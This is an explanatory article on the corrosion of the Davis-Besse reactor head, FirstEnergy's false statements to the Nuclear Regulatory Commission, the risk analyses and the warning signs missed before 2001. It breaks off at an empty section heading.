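# The Davis-Besse reactor head corrosion and the false statements to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

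## What was Davis-Besse, and what did its operator owe the regulator?

Davis-Besse is a nuclear power station on the Ohio shore of Lake Erie, about 20 miles east of Toledo. In March 2002 workers there found a cavity in the steel lid of the reactor. Leaking coolant had corroded about six inches of metal, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressurised water. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US agency that licenses and inspects civilian reactors, had wanted an inspection by 31 December 2001. In autumn 2001 the operator, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FirstEnergy), persuaded the NRC to let the plant run past that date. FirstEnergy made its case with false accounts of earlier inspections, in letters, on calls and at meetings, some of them public. Federal prosecutors later won convictions against two of its engineers, David Geisen and Andrew Siemaszko. The company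 paid $28 million under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors hold off charges while a company meets agreed conditions, and so avoided prosecution.

### The reactor and its lid

The plant has one pressurised water reactor, designed by the American firm Babcock and Wilcox. Uranium fuel heats water inside a thick steel vessel, under enough pressure to keep the water from boiling. Pipes carry the hot water to a steam generator, where it boils a separate supply of water to make steam for the turbines. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review of the affair by the US Congress's auditing agency (then the General Accounting Office), gives the plant's output as 882 megawatts. Three barriers separate the radioactive material from the outside world: the fuel with its metal tubing, the vessel (the barrier that corroded), and a steel containment structure inside a thick concrete building.

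The reactor head is the vessel's removable lid. It is made of carbon steel, weighs 80 tons and is a little over six inches thick. Carbon steel is strong, but acid corrodes it, so a stainless steel lining, also called cladding, covers the inside of the vessel and the underside of the head. Published figures for the lining's thickness range from three-sixteenths of an inch, in GAO's description of the vessel, to three-eighths, in the NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014), a short official history. The lining was designed to resist corrosion, not to hold the reactor's pressure.

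The acid comes from the cooling water, where operators dissolve boric acid to help control the nuclear reaction. Boron absorbs the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Operators also control the reaction by moving control rods in and out of the core. At Davis-Besse, the rods pass through the head inside 69 nozzles, which are alloy tubes about four inches across, welded to the underside of the head. Above the head, bolted joints called flanges connect the nozzles to the mechanisms that drive the rods.

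Coolant can therefore reach the outside of the head either from a leaking flange above it or through a crack in a nozzle or its weld. The escaping water usually flashes to steam and leaves boric acid deposits. The dry crystals do little harm, but acid that stays wet can corrode carbon steel fast. The kind of leak matters because the nozzles, the head and the vessel are all part of what the NRC calls the reactor coolant pressure boundary. The agency allowed up to one gallon a minute of leakage from unidentified sources in the coolant system, but none through that boundary. An operator who found a boundary leak had 36 hours to shut down.

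Inspecting the reactor head was awkward. Metal insulation sat over it, with a gap of only about two inches at the top. Around the base were 18 openings, each five inches by seven, which the court papers call weep holes and GAO calls mouse-holes. Workers pushed a camera on a pole through these openings while an engineer watched the picture on a monitor. The federal appeals court for the region, in an opinion that the NRC (2010) filed in its disciplinary case against Geisen, found that this method could not show the very top of the head or the nozzles there. The nozzles were not numbered, so to record which ones he had seen, an engineer had to work out the camera's position from the numbered stud holes around the rim. Radiation limits also shortened the work, and the 1996 inspection lasted one hour. Prasoon Goyal, the engineer who directed it, noted in an email that Davis-Besse was the only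 Babcock and Wilcox reactor without access doors for reaching the head.

### The refuelling cycle

Workers could not examine or clean the head while the reactor was running, so they normally had to wait for the refuelling outage, the planned shutdown at the end of each of Davis-Besse's two-year fuel cycles. Staff numbered the outages, and those numbers appear in the court papers. The tenth was in 1996, the eleventh in 1998, and the twelfth, which took about six weeks, in 2000. FirstEnergy had planned to begin the thirteenth at the end of March 2002.

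This timetable shaped the dispute because, in the autumn of 2001, anyone assessing the head's condition had to rely on what workers had seen, filmed and written down about a year and a half before, or earlier. A new inspection would have required shutting down the reactor several months before the end of its fuel cycle.

### How the NRC learned about a plant

In 2004 the NRC had about 2,900 staff and oversaw 104 licensed reactors at 65 sites. It kept resident inspectors at every operating plant (Davis-Besse had two during the 2000 outage) and supplemented them with specialists from its regional offices and its headquarters in Maryland. Region III, in Lisle, Illinois, was responsible for Davis-Besse. The inspectors checked operations, maintenance, engineering, emergency planning and radiation protection. Under what the NRC calls a risk-informed approach, they concentrated on the equipment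 and activities the agency considered most important to safety and gave the rest little attention.

Much of the remaining information came from the operators. From April 2000 the NRC graded plants on its own inspection findings and on performance indicators that each operator reported, such as unplanned changes in power and leakage from the coolant system. The grades ran from green, for acceptable performance, through white and yellow to red. Operators also write condition reports, which are internal records of faults at the plant. Before 2001, Davis-Besse called these PCAQs (for "potential condition adverse to quality"). Inspectors could read the reports but had time to follow up only some of them. GAO found that an operator typically produced several hundred a month.

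When a fault at one plant might exist at others, the NRC wrote to the industry. It shared news in information notices and asked questions in generic letters or, for more urgent matters, bulletins. Operators had to answer the questions, but neither generic letters nor bulletins required them to do anything else. The NRC issued one such bulletin, Bulletin 2001-01, in August 2001 after the Oconee plant in South Carolina, a reactor of similar design, turned out to have cracks running around some of its nozzles. Such a crack could let a nozzle blow out of the reactor head.

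The NRC's bulletin gave operators 30 days to describe every head inspection of the past four years, what it had found, and anything that had blocked the view of the bare metal. For high-risk plants, including Davis-Besse, it called for a qualified visual examination of all the nozzles, one that could detect and characterise leakage from a crack despite insulation or old deposits. An operator who did not plan to inspect before 31 December had to explain why the reactor would still meet the NRC's requirements until the inspection. FirstEnergy replied in a series of numbered letters, known as the serial letters. The NRC would have had to issue an order to force a shutdown.

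The NRC and GAO disagreed about how far a regulator should depend on such replies. Commenting on a draft of the audit, the NRC complained that GAO had not acknowledged that it "must rely heavily on its licensees to provide complete and accurate information". GAO added a passage on the operators' duty to provide such information, but held that the NRC's oversight should not rely unduly on that duty. The NRC was surely right that it had to rely on operators, since no staff of its size could check thousands of condition reports a year from each one. But GAO's argument is stronger in this case. The NRC could not tell whether an operator had been accurate just because the operator had a duty to be, and in late 2001 it had very little to check FirstEnergy's own tapes and reports on the condition of the head against.

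### The rules on what operators tell the NRC

Section 50.54(f) of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires a licensee to submit "written statements, signed under oath or affirmation" when the NRC requests them, so that the agency can decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke the licence. The rule applied to FirstEnergy's replies to the bulletin.

Section 50.9, *Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987), is broader. It covers everything a licensee provides to the NRC, sworn or not, and the records that the law or the licence requires it to keep. This information must be "complete and accurate in all material respects". The wording doesn't require the licensee to know of an error, so on its face an honest mistake can breach the rule. The penalties were modest for a business of this kind. According to GAO, the NRC could fine an operator up to $120,000 per violation per day,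 and in fiscal year 2003 it proposed fines totalling $120,000 against two licensees for failing to give complete and accurate information.

The same section requires a licensee to notify the regional office, within two working days, of information that it has identified as having a significant implication for public health and safety. A licensee violates this duty only if it has itself identified the significance and then fails to report. An operator who sees acid on a reactor head and takes it for a housekeeping problem therefore does not have to report it under this paragraph.

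Lying to a federal agency is also a crime, under section 1001 of title 18 of the federal statutes. The United States Code's *Statements or entries generally* (2011) sets out three forms of the offence: concealing a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device", making a materially false statement, and making or using a document that one knows to contain such a statement. The ordinary maximum is five years in prison. The offence does not depend on an oath, so a slide at a meeting or a remark on a conference call can be enough. For a charge of making false statements, the appeals court listed five elements that prosecutors must prove:

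1. The defendant made a statement.
2. The statement was false or fraudulent.
3. The statement was material.
4. The defendant made it knowingly and willfully.
5. It pertained to an activity within the jurisdiction of a federal agency.

In Geisen's appeal, both sides agreed only on the last of these. Unlike a breach of section 50.9, the crime requires that the defendant acted knowingly and willfully. Prosecutors had to show that Geisen knew a statement was false and intended to deceive, which was the main dispute at his trial.

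The two NRC rules may change. The NRC (2026) has announced a comprehensive re-examination of its requirements under an executive order of May 2025. Nuclear News, the American Nuclear Society's magazine, reported in March 2026 that the agency had also approved a leaner programme of routine inspections.

### Timeline, 1996 to 2010

The official accounts disagree on two dates. GAO dates the bulletin to 8 August 2001, while the appeals court gives 3 August. The NRC's digest puts both engineers' convictions in a single verdict in October 2007, but the trial judge had separated Siemaszko's case from the others, and Judge Gibbons (2010) addressed his appeal in a separate opinion, *United States v. Siemaszko*.

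- 1996: Tenth refuelling outage. Workers filmed part of the head.
- 1998: Eleventh refuelling outage.
- April 2000: Twelfth refuelling outage.
- Spring 2001: Inspections at Oconee revealed cracks around the circumference of several nozzles.
- 3 August 2001: The NRC issued Bulletin 2001-01.
- 4 September 2001: FirstEnergy sent its first serial letter in reply.
- 17 October to 30 November 2001: FirstEnergy sent five more letters and met NRC staff several times.
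- 4 December 2001: The NRC agreed to let the plant run until 16 February 2002.
- 16 February 2002: Davis-Besse shut down.
- 6 to 8 March 2002: Workers repairing a cracked nozzle discovered the cavity.
- September 2002: FirstEnergy dismissed Siemaszko and Goyal.
- March 2004: The NRC approved the restart of the plant.
- April 2005: The NRC barred Siemaszko and two other employees from licensed nuclear work for five years. In the same year it proposed a fine of $5.45 million against the company.
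- 4 January 2006: The NRC imposed a five-year bar on Geisen.
- 19 January 2006: A grand jury indicted Geisen, Siemaszko and Rodney Cook, a contractor.
- 20 January 2006: FirstEnergy agreed to pay $28 million.
- October 2007: A jury convicted Geisen on three counts and acquitted Cook.
- 2008: A second jury convicted Siemaszko on three counts.
- February to March 2010: During another refuelling outage, inspectors found flaws in 24 nozzles of the replacement head.
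- 15 July 2010: The appeals court upheld both convictions.

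## How did the reactor head corrode, and how close was an accident?

The damage began with a crack in a nozzle. The nozzles are made of Alloy 600, a mixture of nickel, chromium and iron that resists ordinary corrosion well but can crack under tension in hot reactor water, a process called primary water stress corrosion cracking. Much of the tension comes from the nozzle's weld, which shrinks as it cools and pulls permanently on the tube. The resulting stress can be as high as the level at which the alloy starts to deform. A crack can then develop over years of normal operation.

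Conditions at Davis-Besse favoured cracking. An inspection team that the NRC sent to the plant on 12 March 2002 found that the reactor ran at 605°F, compared with a typical 602°F for plants of this make (NRC, 2002). Cracks form sooner at higher temperatures. The manufacturer had also heat-treated the nozzles at 1,600 to 1,700°F, well below the proper range, which can leave the alloy more prone to cracking. Four of the five cracked nozzles came from a single batch of metal, and at one of the Oconee reactors, 14 of 68 nozzles from the same batch had also cracked.

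All but one of the cracks at Davis-Besse ran along the length of the nozzle, so they did not create the risk of a nozzle blowing out, as the cracks at Oconee had. But if a lengthwise crack goes through the nozzle wall and extends above the weld, coolant can leak into the narrow gap between the nozzle and the head, where it touches bare carbon steel. Two cracks in nozzle 3, near the top of the head, had opened such a path. The longer one reached 1.3 inches above the weld. Stress from the weld falls quickly with height, so a crack grows more slowly as it extends upward, and the inspectors reasoned that this was probably the oldest crack in the nozzle. It was on the downhill side, directly in line with the cavity.

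### Dry acid and wet acid

Reactor coolant contains up to about 2,000 parts per million of boric acid, too little to do much harm. The acid becomes dangerous when evaporation concentrates it. A leak onto a hot reactor head leaves white, popcorn-like crystals, which barely attack the steel while dry because the acid needs water to react with the metal.

Most engineers in the industry and at the NRC pictured deposits on a reactor head as this dry powder. The *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, published in September 2002 by a task force that the NRC set up after the discovery, found that both the industry and the agency had seen the deposits as a problem chiefly because old crystals could hide the traces of a leaking nozzle. They had not considered the deposits a serious threat to the steel.

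Acid on a hot surface can stay wet, though. Crystals that build up around a leak can form a porous crust that draws more solution through it like a wick. Heat also changes the acid itself. Above 302°F it begins to lose water and turn into boric oxide:

2 H₃BO₃ → B₂O₃ + 3 H₂O

Any acid not converted in this way can melt above 365°F into a thick fluid that runs downhill and takes the shape of the surface beneath it. The molten acid still contains between 8 and 14 per cent water and can be highly corrosive. The deposit that forms depends on the leak rate, the path the steam takes out and the impurities in the mixture. Deposits from a flange leak are normally white or pale because the flanges are stainless steel, while a rusty brown deposit indicates that acid has been dissolving iron.

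According to the NRC task force, fast corrosion was possible at leak rates far below the permitted one gallon per minute and too low for the plants' leak detection systems to measure directly.

### How fast the steel dissolved

Engineers estimating how quickly a leak would corrode a reactor head could find published rates that differed by a factor of about 250. In 1988 the NRC had circulated figures of up to 0.019 inches a year at 500°F and up to 4.8 inches a year at lower temperatures. Anyone who applied the 500°F figure to a hot reactor head would have expected almost no damage. But the experiments had not used apparatus that resembled a nozzle in its hole, and evaporating water from a steady leak cools the steel, so the metal beside the leak may be cooler than the rest of the head.

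In 1993 the Babcock and Wilcox owners' group, which represented the utilities that ran these reactors, estimated that a leaking nozzle would corrode away 1.07 cubic inches of the reactor head's steel a year. At that rate a plant could run for at least six years before the head fell short of the engineering code. The estimate relied on tests of a mock-up of a different part, a heater sleeve. The NRC's inspectors found a note in the test report that the figure might be too low, because metal loss was likely to increase as the hole deepened and the acid wetted more surface.

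The owners' group's estimate of the corrosion rate was far too low. The cavity at Davis-Besse exposed about 16.5 square inches of lining beneath more than six inches of missing steel, so the leak had removed roughly 100 cubic inches. At the estimated rate, that would have taken about a century.

In March 1996 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, nevertheless repeated to the NRC that corrosion would take more than six years to erode the safety margins, and that visual inspections would find a leak before then. It concluded that nozzle cracking was mainly an economic matter. The NRC's staff rejected that conclusion, but the agency had already accepted in 1993 that inspections would catch the corrosion in time.

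Better evidence existed by the autumn of 2001. In November, while FirstEnergy was still arguing for its later inspection date, the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, documented a test with a shape, temperature and leak rate much closer to those of a real nozzle. The steel corroded at up to 2.37 inches a year, with the worst damage where the acid entered the gap, a pattern similar to that of the cavities at Davis-Besse. The NRC task force also cited representative tests in which boric acid solutions had dissolved steel at about four inches a year. Some NRC staff knew of these results, but most did not.

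FirstEnergy's own investigators estimated in March 2002 that the crack in nozzle 3 had started around 1990, give or take three years, and had gone through the wall between 1994 and 1996. They estimated that the cavity had grown by an average of two inches a year. On 18 April, Bergendahl, the vice president in charge of the plant, sent the NRC the company's full root cause analysis (*Confirmatory Action Letter Response*, 2002), in which the company concluded that the nozzle had most probably leaked for six to eight years. The NRC's inspectors more cautiously said that the corrosion had gone on for at least four years. The speed of the growth was later disputed, but by all of these early estimates the steel was already dissolving during the April 2000 outage.

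### The discovery

On 27 February 2002, eleven days after the shutdown, FirstEnergy told the NRC that ultrasonic tests had found cracks right through the walls of nozzles 1, 2 and 3. Operators of every other reactor of the same make had found cracked nozzles by the end of November 2001, and NRC staff had thought it very likely that FirstEnergy would find them at Davis-Besse too.

A crew began repairing nozzle 3 on 5 March. Working from below, they expanded the nozzle against the surrounding steel and machined away its cracked lower end. When the tool had cut past the weld, it unexpectedly turned by 15 degrees. The crew stopped and withdrew it, and found that the nozzle had tipped over and was resting against a neighbouring flange. Six and a half inches of steel should have held the nozzle upright, so some of it had to be missing.

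Meanwhile, other workers were washing the boric acid deposits off the head with hot water under high pressure. GAO put the weight of the deposits at about 900 pounds. They were several inches thick around 12 nozzles near the centre, where they blocked the inspection camera. Once the crew had removed the nozzle and the deposits, the hole was visible.

Official accounts give different dates for the discovery because it took several days. The task force used 5 March, when the repair during which the nozzle moved began. FirstEnergy started its investigation and notified the NRC of damage to the head on 6 March. GAO dates the discovery to 7 March. According to the NRC's later digest, workers finished removing the deposits and saw the large cavity on 8 March.

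Ultrasonic tests of all 69 nozzles confirmed cracks in nozzles 1, 2, 3, 5 and 47. The cracks in nozzles 1, 2 and 3 went through the wall, so those nozzles could leak. GAO's figure of three cracked nozzles evidently refers only to them. Nozzle 2 also had a crack that ran partway around the tube and about halfway through its wall. The NRC's bulletin had been about this type of crack. Nozzle 46 showed signs of a possible leak but had no confirmed crack.

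The cavity ran five to seven inches downhill from nozzle 3 towards nozzle 11, was four to five inches wide, and was larger at the top than at the bottom. The NRC's inspectors gave the original thickness of the head as 6.63 inches. All of the carbon steel in the cavity had gone, leaving only the lining to hold back the water. The inspectors measured the lining there at between 0.24 and 0.38 inches, which is the best guide to its thickness. The NRC's digest gives three-eighths of an inch, which is the lining's nominal thickness and matches the top of the measured range. GAO gives three-sixteenths, a general figure for the vessel that is below anything the inspectors measured at the hole. Published areas for the cavity also vary, from 16.5 square inches of exposed lining to about 30 for the entire hole, presumably because its sides sloped.

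The lining had bulged upwards by about an eighth of an inch. Ultrasonic tests suggested it might also have separated from the steel for several inches around the cavity, and later examination found evidence of cracks in the lining. Workers found a second, much smaller cavity, a quarter of an inch deep, behind nozzle 2.

Chance only partly explains the discovery of the hole, although *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary by the US Department of Energy, treats the discovery as a matter of chance and the affair as a near miss. The repair followed from inspections that the NRC had demanded, and a thorough cleaning would have exposed the hole even if the nozzle had stayed upright. But nobody could count on a thorough cleaning, since in 2000 workers had left a thick layer of deposits around the central nozzles. The summary also notes that the industry knew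 of only two earlier cases of corrosion in a reactor head, both from 1987, so few people were looking for a hole.

### What a burst lining would have done

The coolant in this kind of reactor is at about 2,150 pounds per square inch, which puts a force of roughly 35,000 pounds on 16.5 square inches of lining. If the lining had burst, coolant would have escaped through the top of the vessel into the containment building, an event engineers call a loss-of-coolant accident. Control rods would normally stop the nuclear reaction, but radioactive decay would keep heating the fuel, which would need water for a long time.

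The emergency systems supply that water in two stages. Pumps first inject borated water from a large storage tank. When the tank runs low, operators switch the pumps to the containment sump, where spilled coolant collects at the bottom of the building, and the pumps recirculate it. High-pressure pumps handle smaller breaks, which leave the reactor at high pressure, and low-pressure pumps handle large ones. GAO judged that if this cooling had failed, the core would probably have melted and released radioactive material.

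While the plant was shut down, FirstEnergy found that both the sump and the high-pressure pumps had serious defects. The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) describes them in detail:

- **The sump.** On 4 September 2002 the company concluded that loose debris and paint unfit for accident conditions could have blocked the screen over the sump's intake. The defects dated from the plant's construction. Every emergency cooling pump depended on the sump in the second stage, and so did the containment spray, which cools the air in the building and washes radioactive iodine out of it. In 2002 the plant had no procedure for running with a blocked sump.
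- **The high-pressure pumps.** On 22 October 2002 the company identified a design fault in these pumps. The water they pumped also lubricated one of their bearings, and fibres or grit from the sump could destroy it. Tests later confirmed that a pump would fail fairly quickly. The fault did not affect the first stage, when the pumps draw clean water from the tank.

These defects were unrelated to the corrosion, and nobody had noticed them in more than two decades of operation. They matter here because the plant would have needed this equipment if the lining had burst.

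### How long the lining would have held

On 4 May 2004 the NRC published a preliminary estimate that Davis-Besse could have run for 2 to 13 months after 16 February 2002 before the reactor head failed. GAO reported that the NRC was cautious about the figure because the lining contained a complicated network of cracks and nobody knew well how fast the cracks or the corrosion would have progressed.

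Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee carried out structural studies of the head for the NRC's investigation, including laboratory experiments. One of these studies, *Probabilistic Structural Mechanics Analysis of the Degraded Davis-Besse RPV Head*, models the damaged area and tests how much the results depend on the assumptions. A probabilistic model suits the problem because the important quantities, such as the size of the cavity at a given date, are known only within a range.

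The NRC used this work to estimate how likely a break had been in the year before the shutdown. Experts first judged how large the cavity might have been in February 2001 and how long the crack had been growing. The analysts combined these judgements with ranges of growth rates to simulate the following year many times. In each simulation, they compared the damage with the strength of the metal to determine whether the lining would have failed and how large the break would have been. The lining actually held, but the method treats that as one of many outcomes consistent with these judgements and growth rates. The estimate of 2 to 13 months differs because it starts from the head as it was on the day of the shutdown.

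### The odds of core damage

The probability of a break was only the beginning of the calculation. The NRC's accident precursor programme, which has run since 1979, ranks events at American plants by how close they came to severe damage of the reactor core. For Davis-Besse the analysts considered the year from February 2001 to February 2002 and combined the damaged head with the defects in the sump and the pumps. The NRC's main inputs were these:

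| Size of break | Chance in a normal year | Chance with the damaged head | Chance that the sump then fails | Chance that cooling is not recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.0005 | 0.17 | 0.003 | 0.4 |
| Medium | 0.00004 | 0.015 | 0.03 | 0.5 |
| Large | 0.000005 | 0.03 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The figures for the damaged head add up to a roughly one-in-five chance of a loss-of-coolant accident of some size during that year. It would most likely have been a small break, which the plant was well able to handle. A large break was much less likely but far more dangerous, because the rush of water would have carried more debris to the sump.

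The most likely route to core damage was therefore a large break followed by a blocked sump. Its probability was roughly 0.03 × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 5 in 1,000 (the NRC's figure for the whole sequence was 4.4 in 1,000). The second most likely was a medium break in which the operators failed to cool the reactor quickly enough to use the low-pressure pumps. The analysts assumed that the high-pressure pumps would certainly fail in that situation and that the operators had a 6 per cent chance of failing, so this route contributed 0.015 × 0.06, or about 1 in 1,000.

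With the remaining routes included, the probability of core damage rose by a total of 6 in 1,000 for the year. The plant's normal risk in the same model was about 6 in 100,000, so the defects together had raised it a hundredfold. If all 104 American reactors had run at that level of risk, there would have been a core damage accident about every year and a half on average.

The final figure matched the preliminary one that the NRC (2004) had released the previous September. The agency called an event a "significant" precursor if it raised the probability of core damage by more than 1 in 1,000. It counted 18 of these since 1979, four of which carried a higher risk than the head corrosion at Davis-Besse: the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, an event at the Brunswick plant in 1981, one at Shearon Harris in 1991, and a loss of feedwater at Davis-Besse in 1985.

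The result depended heavily on the combination of faults. The damaged head alone would have added about 6 in 10,000 if the sump and pumps had their normally assumed reliability. With an intact head, the sump's defects alone would have added about 1 in a million, and the pumps' fault alone about 3 in a million. Each of these backup defects looked minor when a break was very unlikely, but they mattered more because the corrosion had made a break likely.

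Some of the increase, however, came from a change in how the NRC saw sumps in general. Risk studies had long assumed that a sump would fail about 5 times in 100,000. Newer research suggested that sumps at many American plants were much less reliable than that, even with ordinary amounts of debris. When the analysts left out the extra paint and debris at Davis-Besse, they still got 2 to 4 in 1,000. The extra material added to the risk, but it was not the main reason the sump mattered.

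The analysts could not attach a proper margin of error to the figure of 6 in 1,000, because the methods for estimating breaks and sump failures did not produce one. Instead, they changed the main assumptions one group at a time. Different assumptions about the metal gave results from 3 to 30 in 1,000, and different assumptions about the sump gave results from 2 to 30 in 1,000, leaving aside cases the analysts considered unrealistic. The state of the pumps made less difference. Because much of the input was expert judgement, the figure is best read as between a few in 1,000 and a few in 100. But no combined case fell below 2 in 1,000, and the classification as a significant precursor does not depend on the disputed inputs.

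### The reassuring reading

FirstEnergy and some NRC officials were more reassured by these studies. Electricity Forum's *Possible Ohio nuclear disaster could've been worst in U.S. history, paper reports*, a news item about the 2004 estimate, reports that regulators said the lining could have withstood more than the normal pressure and the plant could have run safely for months. It also reports that the company and some officials believed the containment building would have held in any radioactive steam.

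The precursor analysis supports the claim about pressure. The NRC estimated a 2 in 1,000 chance that an ordinary disturbance at the plant would break the weakened lining, and about a 2 in 100 chance that a complete loss of electrical power would. It assumed the head would certainly give way only in the very rare case that the control rods failed to stop the reactor.

FirstEnergy had originally wanted to run the reactor until the end of March 2002, six weeks after it actually shut down. The NRC's estimate of the head's remaining life ran from mid-April, about two weeks after that planned shutdown, to about a year after it. Even the longer margin would have been enough only if someone found the cavity during that outage. If workers had again left deposits at the centre of the head, the next opportunity to find it would have come about two years later, well after the last month in the estimate.

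The company was probably right that a burst lining alone would not have harmed the public outside the plant. The accident would have reached the core only after further failures, and the containment was intact. Electricity Forum cites the *Cleveland Plain Dealer*'s reply that, even with the steam contained, a ruptured lid would have been the worst American nuclear accident since the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. That is fair as a measure of severity, though Three Mile Island released little radiation.

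In 2004 the NRC also said that the containment and other safety systems "were capable of protecting public health and safety", and for that reason the analysis gave no estimate of a radioactive release. It noted that the corrosion had not affected the containment or the metal tubing around the fuel. But in an accident that damaged the core, the tubing would have failed too, leaving the containment as the last barrier. In the most likely of those accidents, a blocked sump would have cut off water to both the core and the containment spray.

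## What warning signs did the plant and its inspectors have before 2001?

FirstEnergy later estimated that coolant had been leaking through nozzle 3 for four to six years when the April 2000 outage began. The leak left signs in the plant's leak rate, in its air coolers and radiation monitors, and on the reactor head. Staff recorded all of these signs and NRC inspectors knew of most of them, largely why the NRC task force concluded in 2002 that the damage was preventable.

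### The leak rate

From 1995 to mid-1998, Davis-Besse lost no more than about 0.06 gallons of coolant a minute to unidentified leaks. According to GAO, the rate then rose to as much as 0.8 gallons a minute. The known cause of most of that rise was a change the plant made in October 1998 to the discharge pipes of the relief valves on the pressuriser, the tank that keeps the coolant under pressure. Engineers had feared that a bursting safety disk could overstress the valve connections. After the change, steam that seeped past the valves went into the air of the containment building instead of a tank where operators could account for it. Further analysis did not support the engineers' fear, and in May 1999 workers shut the reactor down and restored the pipes.

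After the repair, the leak rate fell only to between 0.15 and 0.25 gallons a minute, so something else was still leaking. NRC inspectors wrote that the repair had been effective, and they did not pursue the remaining leakage because it was far below the limit of one gallon a minute. Operators had no rule for what to do when leakage rose well above its usual level but stayed under the limit.

### The air coolers

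The containment air coolers blow air over cold coils during normal operation and after an accident. Acid particles from a coolant leak can drift through the building and settle on the coils. Staff saw this in 1992 and traced it to a leaking joint in a vent line from the reactor head. They expected negligible corrosion and ran the plant for another year before repairing the joint. By then the acid had corroded the steel to a depth of more than an inch.

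The acid returned in 1998, and workers cleaned the coolers 17 times between November 1998 and May 1999. FirstEnergy blamed the relief valves, but workers cleaned the coolers another 11 times after restoring the pipes. The task force doubted FirstEnergy's explanation even for the first 17 cleanings, because steam at the top of the pressuriser carries much less boron than the coolant does. Neither FirstEnergy nor the NRC had calculated how much acid could have come from the valves.

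Cleaning boric acid from the coolers became routine. The engineer responsible told the task force that he filed the paperwork for the next cleaning as soon as workers had finished the last one, and technicians scheduled other jobs in the building around the cleanings. NRC inspectors reviewed the work in 1999 and 2001, but only to check that the workers were protected from radiation. The cleanings stopped after May 2001. When the reactor shut down in February 2002, workers took fifteen five-gallon buckets of boric acid out of the coolers.

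### The radiation monitors

Radiation monitors draw air from the containment building through filters, and a rise in radioactivity can reveal a coolant leak. Staff normally changed the filters monthly, but from late 1998 they had to change them weekly, and at times daily. In May 1999 the filters began to collect a reddish-brown material, which a laboratory identified as iron oxide. The analyst thought that particles so fine had probably come from "a very small steam leak". The analyst was nearly right, since escaping coolant was corroding carbon steel in the building.

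FirstEnergy put most of its effort into keeping the leak-detection monitors running. It installed four portable filter units to clean the air and moved the sampling points to places where the filters clogged less often. The task force thought moving them had probably made the system worse at finding leaks. In November 1999, FirstEnergy also obtained a licence amendment so that it no longer had to start a shutdown within six hours if one set of monitors failed while the other was out of service. Later it bypassed the iodine monitors, which clogged especially easily. Even so, the monitors went out of service hundreds of times between 1998 and 2002.

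The NRC's resident inspectors described the clogged filters and the rust in their 1999 reports and, as GAO noted, called the problem a "distraction to plant personnel". They also recorded that FirstEnergy planned a thorough search for the source during the 2000 outage. The company seems to have made only its routine checks, and the NRC did not follow up. The project manager at NRC headquarters who handled the licence amendment knew about the coolers but not about the filters, and nobody involved in the review checked the monitors' condition.

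### A rehearsal on a smaller part

In 1998 boric acid leaking from a pressuriser spray valve at the plant completely dissolved one of the nuts holding the valve together, 93 per cent of a second and 30 per cent of a third. The NRC cited the plant for a violation in August 1999, and FirstEnergy promised staff training and a better corrosion procedure.

The hour-long training covered the fact that red or brown boric acid means corroding steel, and the test afterwards included a question on it. Some of the people who dealt with the reactor head in 2000 had not attended, and others had attended but had not absorbed this point. In May 2001 a Davis-Besse engineer presented the lessons of the valve incident at an industry workshop, including that staff had not recognised red-brown deposits as a sign of major metal loss. The last slide read "May your boric acid always be white!" By then, staff had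 been finding rust-coloured deposits on the reactor head for five years. The task force believed the plant should have used the lessons of the valve incident to find the damage to the head by the spring of 2000 at the latest.

### The head inspections of 1996 and 1998

In 1996 Goyal could see only 50 to 60 per cent of the head. He found a light dusting of boric acid, with heavier patches that ranged from white to rust. According to the appeals court, he attributed the deposits to flange leaks in his condition report. But he wrote that it was hard to tell a flange leak from a nozzle leak. He concentrated his corrosion assessment on nozzle 67, near the rim, because nobody could see the steel at the centre.

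The plant's procedure required workers to remove boric acid deposits and engineers to examine the metal underneath. Goyal reported that the deposits and poor access had prevented this. Staff closed his report nearly three years later, partly because they assumed that dry acid would not harm a hot reactor head.

Peter Mainhardt, another engineer, supervised the 1998 inspection. An uneven layer of acid now covered most of the head, with some large lumps, and more of it was red or brown than before. The camera pointed mostly at the insulation above, and the inspection tape doesn't show the centre of the head. Vacuuming removed loose material around the rim but left some that was stuck firmly. Goyal signed the condition report, which recorded that the head had been cleaned "as best as we can".

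### The hold on restart in 2000

At the start of the next outage, on 6 April 2000, engineers found that red-brown acid had run out of the openings around the base of the head and hardened on the flange below. The deposit was an inch and a half thick in one place, and they estimated its total volume at 15 gallons. They attached photographs to the condition report. An engineer began the plant's corrosion checklist and recommended a detailed inspection, but nobody completed the form.

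Siemaszko, who was in charge of the head that year, could not get the camera into 5 of the 18 openings because deposits blocked them. The people inspecting the head were astonished, and on the tape they talk of "mountains" of boron. Siemaszko wrote in a condition report that the head should be free of deposits so that the nozzles could be inspected properly. He then placed a restraint on it, a formal hold that someone had to clear before the plant could restart.

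Geisen, the manager of design basis engineering, removed the restraint on the basis of work that was still to be done. According to the appeals court, he stated that the head would be clean of all boron deposits before it went back into service, but it was not. Once the restraint was removed, the condition of the head apparently no longer prevented a restart.

The usual tools, a putty knife and a vacuum cleaner on poles, left some deposits behind. Some engineers worried that water might enter the gaps around the nozzles and start corrosion, but managers approved a wash with heated water. Crews sprayed the head, knocked off chunks with bars and flushed them out through the openings. The instructions allowed them to stop once they had removed "most" of the deposits.

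Crews washed the head in a single day, on 28 April. Someone then removed the equipment without consulting the engineer who led the job, and a crew moved the head back to the vessel the same day, as scheduled. One manager told the task force that the schedule was a factor in the decision not to clean the head completely. The crews had cleaned large areas around the rim down to bare metal. Acid still filled parts of the two-inch gap beneath the insulation near the top, and the task force found no sign that anyone had inspected the steel there after the wash.

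The plant's records overstated how well the head had been cleaned. The completed work order recorded no deviations. A staff newsletter of 29 April announced that workers had successfully cleaned the head for the first time in the plant's history, and some readers took this to mean the whole head. Quality auditors praised the engineers' "noteworthy persistence" in cleaning it thoroughly, although the auditors had read only the condition report and had not seen the head or the tapes. The task force also learned of a concern about the extent of the cleaning that belonged in the company's ombudsman programme, but it found no record of the concern in the ombudsman's files.

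### The openings nobody cut

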